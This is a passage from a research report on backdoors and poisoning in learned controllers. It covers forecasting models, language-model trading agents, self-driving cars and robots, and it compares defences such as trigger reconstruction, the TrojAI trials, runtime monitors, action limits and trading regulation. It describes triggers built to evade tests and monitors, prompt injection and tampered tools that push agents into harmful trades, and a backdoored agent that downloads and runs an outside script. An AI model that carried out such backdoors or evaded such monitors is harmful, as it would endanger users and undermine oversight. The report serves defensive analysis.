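The experiments used three sets of traffic measurements from Californian highways, one set of weather records, and one set of temperatures and loads from electricity transformers. The table gives average errors across three forecasting models. The last two columns show how far the predictions were from the attacker's pattern. For those columns, the clean models were tested on inputs without the trigger. Errors can be compared within a row but not between rows.

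| Dataset | Normal error, clean | Normal error, backdoored | Distance from attacker's pattern, clean | Distance from attacker's pattern, backdoored and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (transformers) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

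On the traffic data, the triggered models reproduced the attacker's pattern about as accurately as they predicted ordinary traffic. The attack did not make normal forecasts noticeably less accurate, and the large improvement on the weather data probably comes from variation between training runs.

*BackTime*'s elaborate trigger was not always necessary. On PEMS04, one of the simpler methods Lin and colleagues tested for comparison had the same average error. On one of the three models, a fixed random trigger did better, with an error of 16.67 compared with *BackTime*'s 25.92. This matters for markets because a fixed pattern would be easier to produce there than one the attacker has to recalculate from the latest data.

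In *BackTime*, the false movement begins immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every affected series. The TDBA attack in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) removes both restrictions. The attacker chooses a delay for each series, and the network that generates the trigger takes those delays as an extra input. The trigger therefore determines where in its prediction the forecasting model puts the false movement.

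TDBA was tested on the same three traffic datasets, weather records and another set of transformer data, using the same poisoning rates. On the weather data, the better of its two versions had an average error of 3.48 where the false movement should appear, compared with 23.22 for *BackTime*. The advantage was smaller on the other datasets, such as PEMS03, where the errors were 17.21 for TDBA and 22.04 for *BackTime*.

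The weather comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. *BackTime* did worse than a fixed random trigger, which involved no design and had an error of 13.42. *BackTime* was built for a single fixed position, but the test required a different random delay in each series.

The delay is also short. A seven-step pattern has to fit inside a 12-step forecast, so it can start at most five steps late. Each step in the traffic data is five minutes, which makes the longest delay 25 minutes. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants congestion two and a half hours later, or a predicted rise in a share price several days later, but their traffic experiments do not test delays that long, and none of their experiments use share-price data.

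The backdoor takes effect immediately, despite the delay. The model produces its whole forecast at once, while the trigger is still in its input data, and only the predicted movement comes later. A trading system that acts on the forecast might buy right away.

Neither study used financial data or tested a trading decision. Both mention share prices only as a possible application. To extend the results to trading, an experimenter would have to add a rule that converts forecasts into orders and measure whether the false forecasts changed those orders.

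The trigger may also cost too much to produce with real trades. Lin and colleagues limited its size to a fifth of each series' standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. If the $50 stock in the worked example had a standard deviation of $5, a trigger at that limit would move the price by $1. The attacker would have to buy a net 200,000 shares to do this, as many as the victim buys. The attacker would also have to do this in several stocks at once, or alter the victim's data feed directly instead.

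If an attacker altered past share prices to plant a trigger, a buyer could discover the change by comparing two copies, since several companies keep these records. Data that only one supplier sells, such as scores for the mood of news articles, would be harder to check. However, share prices are hard to predict, and Lin and colleagues found that hard-to-predict moments were easier to poison. If that also holds for financial data, a model might learn a false pattern more readily because there are few real patterns to learn instead.

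### Attacks on language-model traders

Three recent studies test attacks on language-model traders, but all three manipulate an unaltered model while it is running. They show how wrong information or instructions become trades, but not that a backdoor in the model would have the same effect.

*TradeTrap*, published in December 2025, covers the widest range of attacks. Yan and colleagues gave each agent $5,000 and replayed one month of prices for about 100 large American companies, in technology and other industries. They changed one part of the system at a time. The table gives the agents' returns over the month.

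| What the attacker changes | Adaptive agent, clean | Adaptive agent, attacked | Procedural agent, clean | Procedural agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social-media posts | 11.59% | 5.26% | – | 5.83% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored record of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

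The biggest loss came from false information about the agent's holdings. The software kept reporting that the procedural agent owned shares, so the agent kept selling. Because the system allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares, the agent built up a very large bet that prices would fall while the market rose. Its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. For the adaptive agent, the software falsely reported that it owned none of a particular stock, and the agent bought more of it at every step. It made money because the price happened to rise.

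Yan and colleagues also replaced the agent's data tool with a malicious one that worked normally until a chosen date. It then reported that Microsoft shares had fallen by 61%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on Microsoft and Apple. The trigger is hidden in ordinary software that an engineer could read, and the language model responds sensibly to the false prices.

The evidence covers only one month of trading without fees, so the small differences may be due to chance. Yan and colleagues also describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under fake news as close to its clean baseline, but they report clean returns below 1% for that type of agent. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that procedural agents resist fake news.

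Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, studied systems in which several agents share the work. They used prices, news and social-media posts from January to March 2026 for Bitcoin and four large technology companies, and tried to push the system's daily decision towards buying or selling. They counted an attack as successful when the decision changed to the attacker's choice, and left out days when the system would have made that choice anyway.

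Fabricated articles in 10% of the news changed between 19% and 22% of decisions. Hidden instructions in social-media posts changed between 24% and 30% of decisions. Tampering with the instructions given to the risk manager, which made the final decision, changed between 96% and 99% of decisions.

But changing an agent's decision does not always change its trades. When Na and colleagues calculated the effect of each successful attack on a $100,000 portfolio, the median was $0 for four of the five types of attack. For instance, an order to sell does nothing if the portfolio holds no shares. Even the attack on the risk manager cost the victim an average of only $43 per attempt. In the worked example, an attack like this would often lead to the outcome in the last row of the table, where the attacker has 40,000 shares and no buyer. The backtest assumes that trades do not move prices, so it cannot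 measure an attacker's profit.

Na and colleagues tested a design in which three analysts voted on the decision. False news aimed at one analyst produced the purchase the attacker wanted on 44% of days, often because another analyst would have voted to buy anyway. Attacking two analysts raised this to 69%. By contrast, one backdoor could control the whole vote if all three analysts used the same backdoored model and saw the trigger. The researchers did not test this, and their attackers had no access to the model's weights.

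In September 2026, Wang and Saxena tested how individual models respond to a false headline. They gave three commercial models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

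They then simulated a market in which many such agents read the same news. With 200 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 92% of runs. An attacker who had sold the stock short could profit by buying it back at the lower price. However, the simulation doesn't subtract the attacker's trading costs, and the price usually recovered within minutes.

An attacker can therefore make these models sell without planting anything in them, but a backdoor would make the attack more precise and easier to hide. A false report about an investigation may affect every trader who believes it, and journalists or the company can expose the lie. A harmless-looking phrase that affects only the victim's model would leave much less to investigate.

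Investigators may also struggle to tell such a phrase from an ordinary quirk. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the text of a 2013 hoax, a false report about Barack Obama that someone posted after hacking the Associated Press's Twitter account. Gemini sold in 28% of cases. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%, apparently because it no longer recognised the hoax. An investigator who saw only those two results might suspect that "the President" was a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the model.

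Almost nothing is known about real backdoors in language-model traders. Yan and colleagues list them as a risk but do not test one, and Wang and Saxena's trading experiments use unmodified commercial models. The closest evidence comes from Boisvert and colleagues, whose backdoored language agents made malicious software calls in customer-service and web tasks. Placing an order is also a software call, so an attacker could probably train an agent to do it in the same way. To profit, the attacker would also need the agent to choose the right stock, direction and size, and the order to pass any checks between the model and the exchange.

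### How quickly the losses can grow

The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, an American trading firm, describes an accident in which an old instruction started working again inside a system that could place orders.

Knight had stopped using a program called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In July 2012, its engineers prepared new software for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new software.

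When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old program, Power Peg. It should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so it kept sending orders. The procedural agent in *TradeTrap* also kept trading without an accurate record of what it had already done.

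In about 45 minutes, Knight's system responded to 212 customer orders with more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, because those servers then activated Power Peg too.

The accident supports the claim that a trading system can do enormous damage before people understand what is wrong. It also shows that harmful behaviour can stay hidden for years until a routine-looking signal sets it off. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on this warning.

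The Knight incident doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant a trigger in a learned model, because Power Peg was ordinary code and no attacker was involved. Engineers could find the cause by reading the program and comparing the eight servers. A backdoor in a neural network might be on every server, with no readable instruction to find. Knight's loss also doesn't indicate what an attacker would have earned, because the money went to traders who couldn't have known the orders were coming.

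## Would testing, inspection or monitoring catch it?

A buyer who receives a finished controller can test it, inspect its parameters, monitor it while it runs and limit what it can do. None of this requires the training records, which a supplier may refuse to share.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a buyer runs a controller 10,000 times in a simulator and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

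$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

This is a useful limit on natural failures if the runs resemble the conditions in which the controller will work. A deliberate trigger breaks that condition. Let q be the share of test runs in which the trigger appears by chance, and s the attack success rate. The backdoor then causes failures in a share qs of the runs, and the clean record shows only that

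$$q s \lesssim \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

A controller that crashes every time it meets the trigger (s = 1) is consistent with the test record if the trigger appears in fewer than 3 in 10,000 runs. An attacker who chooses to show the trigger raises its frequency, q, to 1, so the failure rate becomes s. If the trigger never appeared in testing, the 10,000 runs contain no information about s.

Testing can expose a trigger that ordinary traffic produces. If two cars passing together make up 0.13% of passing manoeuvres, a test car has a 95% chance of meeting that trigger within about 2,300 manoeuvres, or six to seven weeks at fifty a day. A precise sequence is much harder to find. If the trigger is one particular series of ten moves by the car ahead, with five possible moves at each step, there are almost 9.8 million possible series. A tester who tried 10,000 of them would have a 0.1% chance of finding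 the right one.

The same arithmetic applies to test mileage. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its maker must drive it 300 million miles without a death. Miles on the same roads in the same weather are not independent, so they provide less evidence. After an update to the controller, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Even a perfect record would only show how the car drives when nobody is trying to set off a backdoor.

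A backtest, which replays past prices to a trading agent, has the same weakness and less data. Ten years contain about 2,500 trading days. If none of them produces a disastrous loss, the disaster rate is probably below one day in 830. This estimate assumes that days are independent, but turbulent markets tend to last for weeks. The replay also cannot include a phrase that nobody has published yet or a price pattern that the attacker has not yet traded.

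Attackers can also design the trigger itself to get past statistical checks. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the trigger's effect on the system so small that a test with limited data would not distinguish it from normal variation.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Instead of waiting for a trigger to appear, an inspector can search for one. Trigger reconstruction looks for a small change to the controller's observations that makes it misbehave in many different situations. In the simplest version, the inspector picks an action a and searches for a mask m, which marks the part of the observation to change, and a pattern Δ to put there:

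$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{s} -\log \pi\big(a \,\big|\, (1-m)\circ s + m\circ\Delta\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m\rVert$$

The first term is small when the altered observations make the controller choose action a. The second penalises large changes. If a tiny patch is enough to produce one action almost everywhere, while every other action needs a much larger patch, the inspector has probably found a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, works this way.

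BIRD and SHINE, the two defences that failed against InfrectroRL's edited weights, adapt the idea to controllers. They look for a trigger that lowers the controller's rewards, then fine-tune the controller to ignore it. *BehaviorGuard* compared them with other defences. The table shows how backdoored agents performed when the trigger was present. Without a trigger or a defence, the agents scored 445 in Breakout and won 48.7% of games in You Shall Not Pass.

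| Defence | Breakout score | You Shall Not Pass, games won | Time, including 1,000 evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 18.3% | 14 minutes |
| Neural Cleanse | 23 | – | – |
| Further training | 309 | 27.7% | – |
| BIRD | 404 | 43.6% | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 571 | 47.2% | 6.8 hours |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 518 | 47.8% | 35 minutes |

The Breakout trigger was a patch of pixels, and Neural Cleanse did not help against it, which Yu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger. SHINE did best in Breakout, but the scores varied by more than 100 points from run to run, so its lead over *BehaviorGuard* means little. Yu and colleagues also write that SHINE struggles when the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, but in You Shall Not Pass it finished within one percentage point of their own method.

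SHINE was less effective against attacks that keep rewards within their normal range, as the "inception" attack does. It recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, and BIRD recovered 64%. We would expect this from methods that look for abnormal rewards.

A more basic problem is that the search covers only the kinds of trigger the inspector has thought to describe. A search over small patches will not find a trigger that is a sequence of lane changes. The inspector could search over the movements of nearby cars instead, but would have to simulate a drive to test each guess, and the number of possible movements is enormous.

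The other approach is to examine the network's internals without looking for a particular trigger. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical anomalies and usually relies on a collection of controllers already known to be clean or backdoored. A related method measures how strongly each part of the observation affects the agent's estimates of future reward. An input that affects those estimates far more than it should may be part of a trigger.

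### What TrojAI found

The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Evaluators trained sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to contain a backdoor. The teams could not see the models used for the final scoring.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives results for two rounds on reinforcement learning. It measures success with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The average AUC was 0.989 in August 2023, with 296 agents that had to cross a grid containing lava, and 0.947 in September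 2024, with 48 agents in a memory task.

Those averages include only the detectors that met a minimum standard, 19 in the first round and 17 in the second, so they show how well good detectors performed rather than typical ones. In a round on software that recognises malicious Windows programs, no detector met the standard. The evaluators then lowered it, and the five detectors that qualified averaged only 0.721. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on one kind of model often fails on another.

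In the second reinforcement-learning round, the detectors were right about 95% of the time for agents with lower average rewards and 85% of the time for those with higher ones. They also did worse when the backdoor worked more reliably. A competent attacker's agent is therefore probably harder to detect than the average agent in the trial.

A detector with a high AUC can still give a buyer mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of backdoored controllers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one published controller in a thousand has a backdoor. Among 1,000 controllers, it will flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A buyer can use such a detector to choose which controllers to examine more closely, but not to reject controllers without further checks.

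The agents in these rounds were also small networks in grid worlds. Vyas and colleagues object that the TrojAI approach requires hundreds of example models. A carmaker would have to train many clean and backdoored versions of its own driving system, and each could take a great deal of computing.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis was faster but lost much of its effectiveness on large networks. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search. That matters for robots and trading agents built on such models.

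Inspectors also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which arose because models had learned misleading shortcuts from their data. As with the rare road sign, finding a weakness doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Even when an inspector finds a real backdoor, no known method is certain to remove it. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's methods reduced the threat but could leave some vulnerabilities behind.

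### Why some backdoors are undetectable

No future detector can be guaranteed to catch every backdoor, because some are undetectable for mathematical reasons. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about models trained on labelled examples.

In the first, the inspector can run the model as often as they like but cannot see inside it. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. To activate the backdoor, an inspector would have to forge one, and cryptographers believe that no realistic amount of computing can do that.

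In the second, the inspector sees everything, including the architecture, weights and training data. This result covers algorithms that learn from random features, which means they transform the input with randomly chosen numbers and learn from the transformed version. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but replaces the random numbers with ones that hide a backdoor. To tell these numbers from genuinely random ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers assume is too hard.

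Both results depend on those cryptographic assumptions, an inspector with limited computing power, and an attacker who controls the model or the randomness in its training. Under these conditions, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

The theorems show that an attacker can build some backdoors that escape inspection, but not that every backdoor an attacker is likely to use would escape it. The TrojAI detectors found many backdoors that had been planted by other methods. The second theorem does not cover the deep networks that usually drive cars or move robots. The first would apply to a controller as well as a classifier, but its trigger is a long code in which every digit matters. Camera noise would destroy such a code, but a news item or a data file could carry it intact, so the first theorem is more worrying for a trading agent that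 reads text than for a car that relies on cameras.

An attacker who can only contribute training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026) explains why in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let V(x) be the attacker's secret rule, equal to 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies m examples labelled according to V, and ordinary training produces a model that reacts to the trigger, so the training program has learned V from m examples. A defender with m such labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule with the same guarantee of accuracy. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker's training would have failed too.

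Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but did no better than chance when recovering the secret amounted to a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument applies only if the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a car's owner will not have before the first attack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not finding out whether a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attacks that write the weights directly, such as InfrectroRL.

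### Monitoring the controller at work

A monitor can check the controller's actions, internal activity or observations for signs that the controller has started to behave abnormally. It does not need a list of possible triggers to do this.

*BehaviorGuard* examines the actions. Yu and colleagues first record how likely the controller is to choose each action during clean runs, and calculate the average μ and standard deviation σ of each probability. At every step t of a later run, they compute a drift score from the current probabilities p:

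$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the probability of accelerating is usually 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a step where it is 0.25 adds 0.5 to the score, while a step where it is 0.90 adds 98. The monitor then combines the average score over the run with the share of unusual steps. For agents that compete with each other, it also measures how abruptly the pattern of scores changes.

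On four Atari games with pixel triggers, the monitor's AUC was above 0.90. In three contests where the trigger was an opponent's behaviour, it detected 88% to 92% of the triggered runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Without the measure of abrupt change, it detected only 45% to 52%.

A false-alarm rate of 1%, though low for an experiment, is high for a fleet. If each run were a car journey, a thousand cars each making four journeys a day would produce about forty false alarms daily.

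Yu and colleagues claim that backdoored policies "inevitably" show some drift even when the trigger is absent. This may be common, but the digital-signature method is an exception because it leaves the model's outputs on ordinary inputs unchanged. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who train a controller to keep its drift low, which could be done by adding the drift score to the training penalties. The monitor also needs trustworthy clean runs for comparison, and may need new ones when the opponents change or the controller is updated.

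In 2024, Vyas and colleagues published an activation-space detector, an early example of monitoring a controller's internal activity. They trained an agent to cross a grid with a river of lava. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, which made the agent walk into the lava. They recorded the activity of 64 artificial neurons during 10,000 episodes without the trigger to find the normal range of each. The detector raised an alarm if too many neurons went outside their range.

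The best version of the detector caught 92% of the episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it. Vyas and colleagues chose it from nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm thresholds by comparing the results on triggered episodes. A real defender has no triggered episodes to compare, so the detector would probably do worse in use. It also judged whole episodes, and the experiment does not show whether the alarm would come before the agent reached the lava.

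### Replacing what the controller sees

Some defences alter suspicious observations before they reach the controller. One such method, which Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, keeps only the kinds of variation found in clean observations. When Vyas and colleagues tested it in Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen but left their missing-tile trigger in place. The calculation took several days, longer than training the agent.

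In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) train a second network on 50,000 clean steps to predict the next observation from the previous observation and action. If the real observation differs too much from the prediction, the controller acts on the prediction instead. Small errors in a prediction can cause large errors in movement, so they also train the network to produce observations that lead the controller to the right action.

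They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by distorting its observations for one or two steps in every twenty. In the harder test, the better-trained of their two agents scored 64 under attack, compared with 2,994 normally. The defence raised its score to 3,085. A version of the defence without the extra training, which had learned only to predict observations accurately, raised it to 679. They do not report how often the defence missed a trigger or replaced a genuine observation.

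This method suits triggers that someone inserts into the data, because those break the normal connection between one moment and the next. If the trigger is another car changing lanes, that connection stays intact, and the controller needs the data about the car's real movement. Replacing real observations could also be dangerous. If a child runs into the road, the scene will differ sharply from the prediction, and a defence that substitutes the expected empty road would cause an accident. A safer design would treat the difference as a reason to slow down.

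### What to do after an alarm

After five consecutive steps look abnormal, *BehaviorGuard* replaces the controller's action half of the time with the action that was most common at the same step in clean runs. This works in an Atari game because the game starts in much the same way every time. Car journeys vary, so a car's usual action 400 steps into a journey doesn't indicate what it should do at the next junction.

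The waiting time also matters, because a controller that makes ten decisions a second takes half a second to complete five steps. In the *Stop-and-Go* crash, the payload was designed to close the gap in about one second, so the monitor would let through about half of the actions remaining before the crash.

Vyas and colleagues suggest handing a car over to a human operator. A person who has not been watching the road usually needs several seconds to take over safely, so the car also needs a backup in the meantime, such as a simpler controller that can keep it in its lane, increase the gap ahead and stop it in a safe place. That controller should not use the suspect network, because the same trigger might then affect it too. A robot arm can often stop where it is, but one holding a heavy object over somebody should not release it.

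A trading system can stop sending new orders and cancel any unfilled ones. It should not automatically sell everything it owns, because an attacker who had sold the stock short would profit from the resulting fall in price. A person can close the positions gradually after checking them against the broker's records.

In each case, the operator should save the observations from before the alarm, because they may contain the trigger. Kaneko's defender needs these examples to reconstruct the attacker's rule. The operator should also suspend other copies of the same controller if it is safe to do so, since they will all react to the same signal.

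Every response to an alarm gives attackers something new to exploit. If an alarm makes a car stop on the motorway or takes a trading firm out of the market, an attacker who can set off the alarm may not need the original payload.

### Limits that the controller cannot override

An action limit blocks certain actions whatever the reason for them, so it restricts even an undetectable backdoor. The limit must run outside the learned controller and use information that the backdoor cannot falsify.

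An emergency brake measures the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the middle of the *Stop-and-Go* trigger region, the gap is 2.36 metres and is closing at 2.03 metres per second, so the time to collision is about 1.2 seconds. A brake designed to act at 1.5 seconds would already be slowing the car, whatever the controller commanded. But an emergency brake can only add braking, so it could not stop a payload that brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. The payload that started the traffic jam braked no harder than a car does in ordinary driving.

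Speed and force limits protect people near a robot. A speed limit makes a violent swing much less dangerous because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms carries 20 joules at 2 metres per second but only 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A limit at the lower speed would also block many of the extreme commands that *TrojanTO* found easiest to teach. But neither speed nor force limits would stop a robot from slowly tipping a pan of boiling water over someone's hand.

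In trading, a pre-trade check rejects an order that is too large, too far from the current price or too similar to one the system has just sent. A maximum of 20,000 shares per order would stop the 200,000-share purchase in the earlier example. But the backdoored agent could send ten orders of 20,000 shares instead, so the firm also needs a limit on the total.

Suppose the firm sets that total at 100,000 shares because its normal business requires it. With the same prices and costs as before, an attacker who holds 36,000 shares sells them at an average of 16 cents above the starting price:

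$$36{,}000 \times (0.16 - 0.07) - 1{,}200 = \$2{,}040$$

The attacker still profits, though by much less than the $12,000 in the original example, and the victim overpays by $16,000. Every order was within the limits. With these costs, the firm would have to cap the total at about 72,000 shares to make the attack unprofitable for any size of holding.

Financial regulators already require such checks. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, the firm must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's backdoored agent should be unable to switch them off. The SEC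 found that Knight Capital had broken this rule.

The European Union's rules list more of the individual controls. They are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the main directive on financial markets, and in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Investment firms must test their trading algorithms before use and monitor them in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent to an exchange. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, they must also stop it until a member of staff switches it back on.

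Both sets of rules mostly let the firm decide how large the limits are. They address errors and runaway programs, and a backdoored agent that places one plausible order doesn't look like either.

The EU regulation also requires a kill switch, which lets the firm immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. This would limit the losses from a payload that keeps trading. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes instead of 45 might have saved around $400 million. But a kill switch can't reverse completed trades. If the agent buys 100,000 shares within its limits in a few seconds, the attacker will have sold their own shares before anyone reaches the switch.

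## Is this a distinct risk?

The argument for treating hidden triggers as a separate risk has five premises:

1. Organisations deploy controllers built from data, models or simulators that they do not control.
2. Good performance in normal conditions is no evidence that a trigger is absent.
3. The attacker chooses when the failure happens.
4. Copies of one model share one backdoor.
5. Movements and trades can do harm before anyone intervenes.

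All five are at least partly true, but they can all be true of ordinary malware in a software update too. So the argument also has to show that a hidden trigger can do something other attacks can't, or can do the same things with fewer resources.

### Parts from outside suppliers

Many organisations rely on models they did not train. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. About 9% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers and 5% in finance and insurance, so the survey describes AI development in general better than it describes driving or trading. A large carmaker that trains on its own recordings depends less on outsiders than a start-up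 that downloads a robot model.

Even that carmaker probably buys its chips. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack that splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so they produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. One small circuit on the chip detects those values, and another forces the model to give the answer the attacker chose. In tests on image classifiers, the simplest version worked every time. Without the malicious chip, the trigger caused an error less than 1% of the time.

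Robots that use language models have even more suppliers. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, lists saved models, add-on modules and integration scripts among the parts an attacker could tamper with. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot that inherits a trigger phrase, such as "for testing only", from its language model. The phrase would suppress the robot's safety-related behaviour.

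The premise therefore holds for many deployers, but relying on a supplier does not mean that the supplier will attack. The 48.1% presumably includes people who use models from well-known companies, which would lose a great deal if anyone caught them planting a backdoor.

### Normal behaviour and chosen timing

The second premise is slightly too strong. A good test record is evidence against triggers that the tests happened to include, but not against any others.

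Some backdoors stay hidden even if the tester shows the model the right trigger. HAMLOCK does nothing until the model runs on the malicious chip. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, which does nothing until the buyer adapts the model using a lightweight method called prompt learning. Before adaptation, in one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean model. Afterwards it worked in close to 99% of standard image tests. Two of the six defences tried, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated every poisoned model as clean. A buyer who tests only the downloaded model can therefore miss a backdoor that a test of the finished system might reveal.

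The attacker's choice of timing distinguishes a backdoor from an accidental defect, provided that the attacker can produce the trigger and ordinary events rarely do. Malware and remote access also let an attacker choose the timing, however, and adversarial examples also escape ordinary testing, so neither timing nor escaping tests is unique to backdoors.

Some triggers need nobody to present them, but the attacker then loses some control over the timing and, in the three examples here, cannot choose a particular day. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes robots controlled by language models that switched to a malicious command after 20 steps. The attack worked in every trial but one, in which the robot started so close to the door that it left the room before step 20. *Silent Sabotage* explains that this failure was not the model "disobeying the instruction", which suggests that the hidden rule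 may have been in the model's instructions instead of its weights. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of a language model's input. For an agent whose input grows as it works, length could act as a rough clock. In *StepTrigger* (2026), the trigger is the contact state of a legged robot.

### One trigger in a fleet of 10,000 cars

The number of cars a backdoor affects depends on how many receive the trigger before anyone responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of 10,000 cars runs the same backdoored controller and the trigger works half the time. If the trigger is placed at a junction that 200 of the cars pass each day, spread over 16 hours, it affects about one car every ten minutes. If the trigger is a time of day, such as eight in the morning, when 12% of the fleet is on the road, it affects about 600 cars at once.

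| Trigger | Cars that receive it before anyone responds | Cars that carry out the payload | Demonstrated for driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car's manoeuvre | 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes, in closed-loop simulation |
| Object at the junction, removed after half an hour | 6 | 3 | Only on recorded or edited camera images |
| Date and time (8 a.m. on a chosen day) | 1,200 | 600 | Not in the driving studies above |
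| Map update sent to every car, active from 8 a.m. | 1,200 | 600 | Not in the driving studies above |
| Same map update, sent first to 5% of the fleet | 60 | 30 | Not in the driving studies above |

If one payload in five happens close enough to another road user to cause a crash, the date trigger causes 120 crashes and the object at the junction probably causes one or none. Unrelated faults that each gave a car a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing on any day would cause about one crash a day across the fleet, so it would take four months to reach 120. The manufacturer could investigate the first few and take the cars off the road. With the date trigger, all 120 crashes could happen within minutes, before the manufacturer could respond.

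The most damaging triggers in the table therefore have the least evidence behind them. The nearest demonstration is Lazarus, an attack on language-model agents by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, he changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model and asked it to repair a server program. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. TechRadar mentions a date as another possible trigger, but the test it describes used the error message.

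A date can act as a trigger only if the controller receives it. A network that steers from camera images may have no clock input, but many trading agents and language-model agents do receive the date. A tester who suspects a date trigger could move the clock forward and try every date, since ten years contain only about 3,650. This could miss the trigger if the attacker has combined the date with another signal.

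Like a backdoor, an ordinary programming error is in every copy of the software and may appear on a particular date, but with a backdoor, someone knows the date in advance.

### Copies that their owners have changed

Copies of a model become less alike when different companies fine-tune them. Boisvert and colleagues showed that backdoors in language agents could survive fine-tuning, but left open whether a learned robot movement would.

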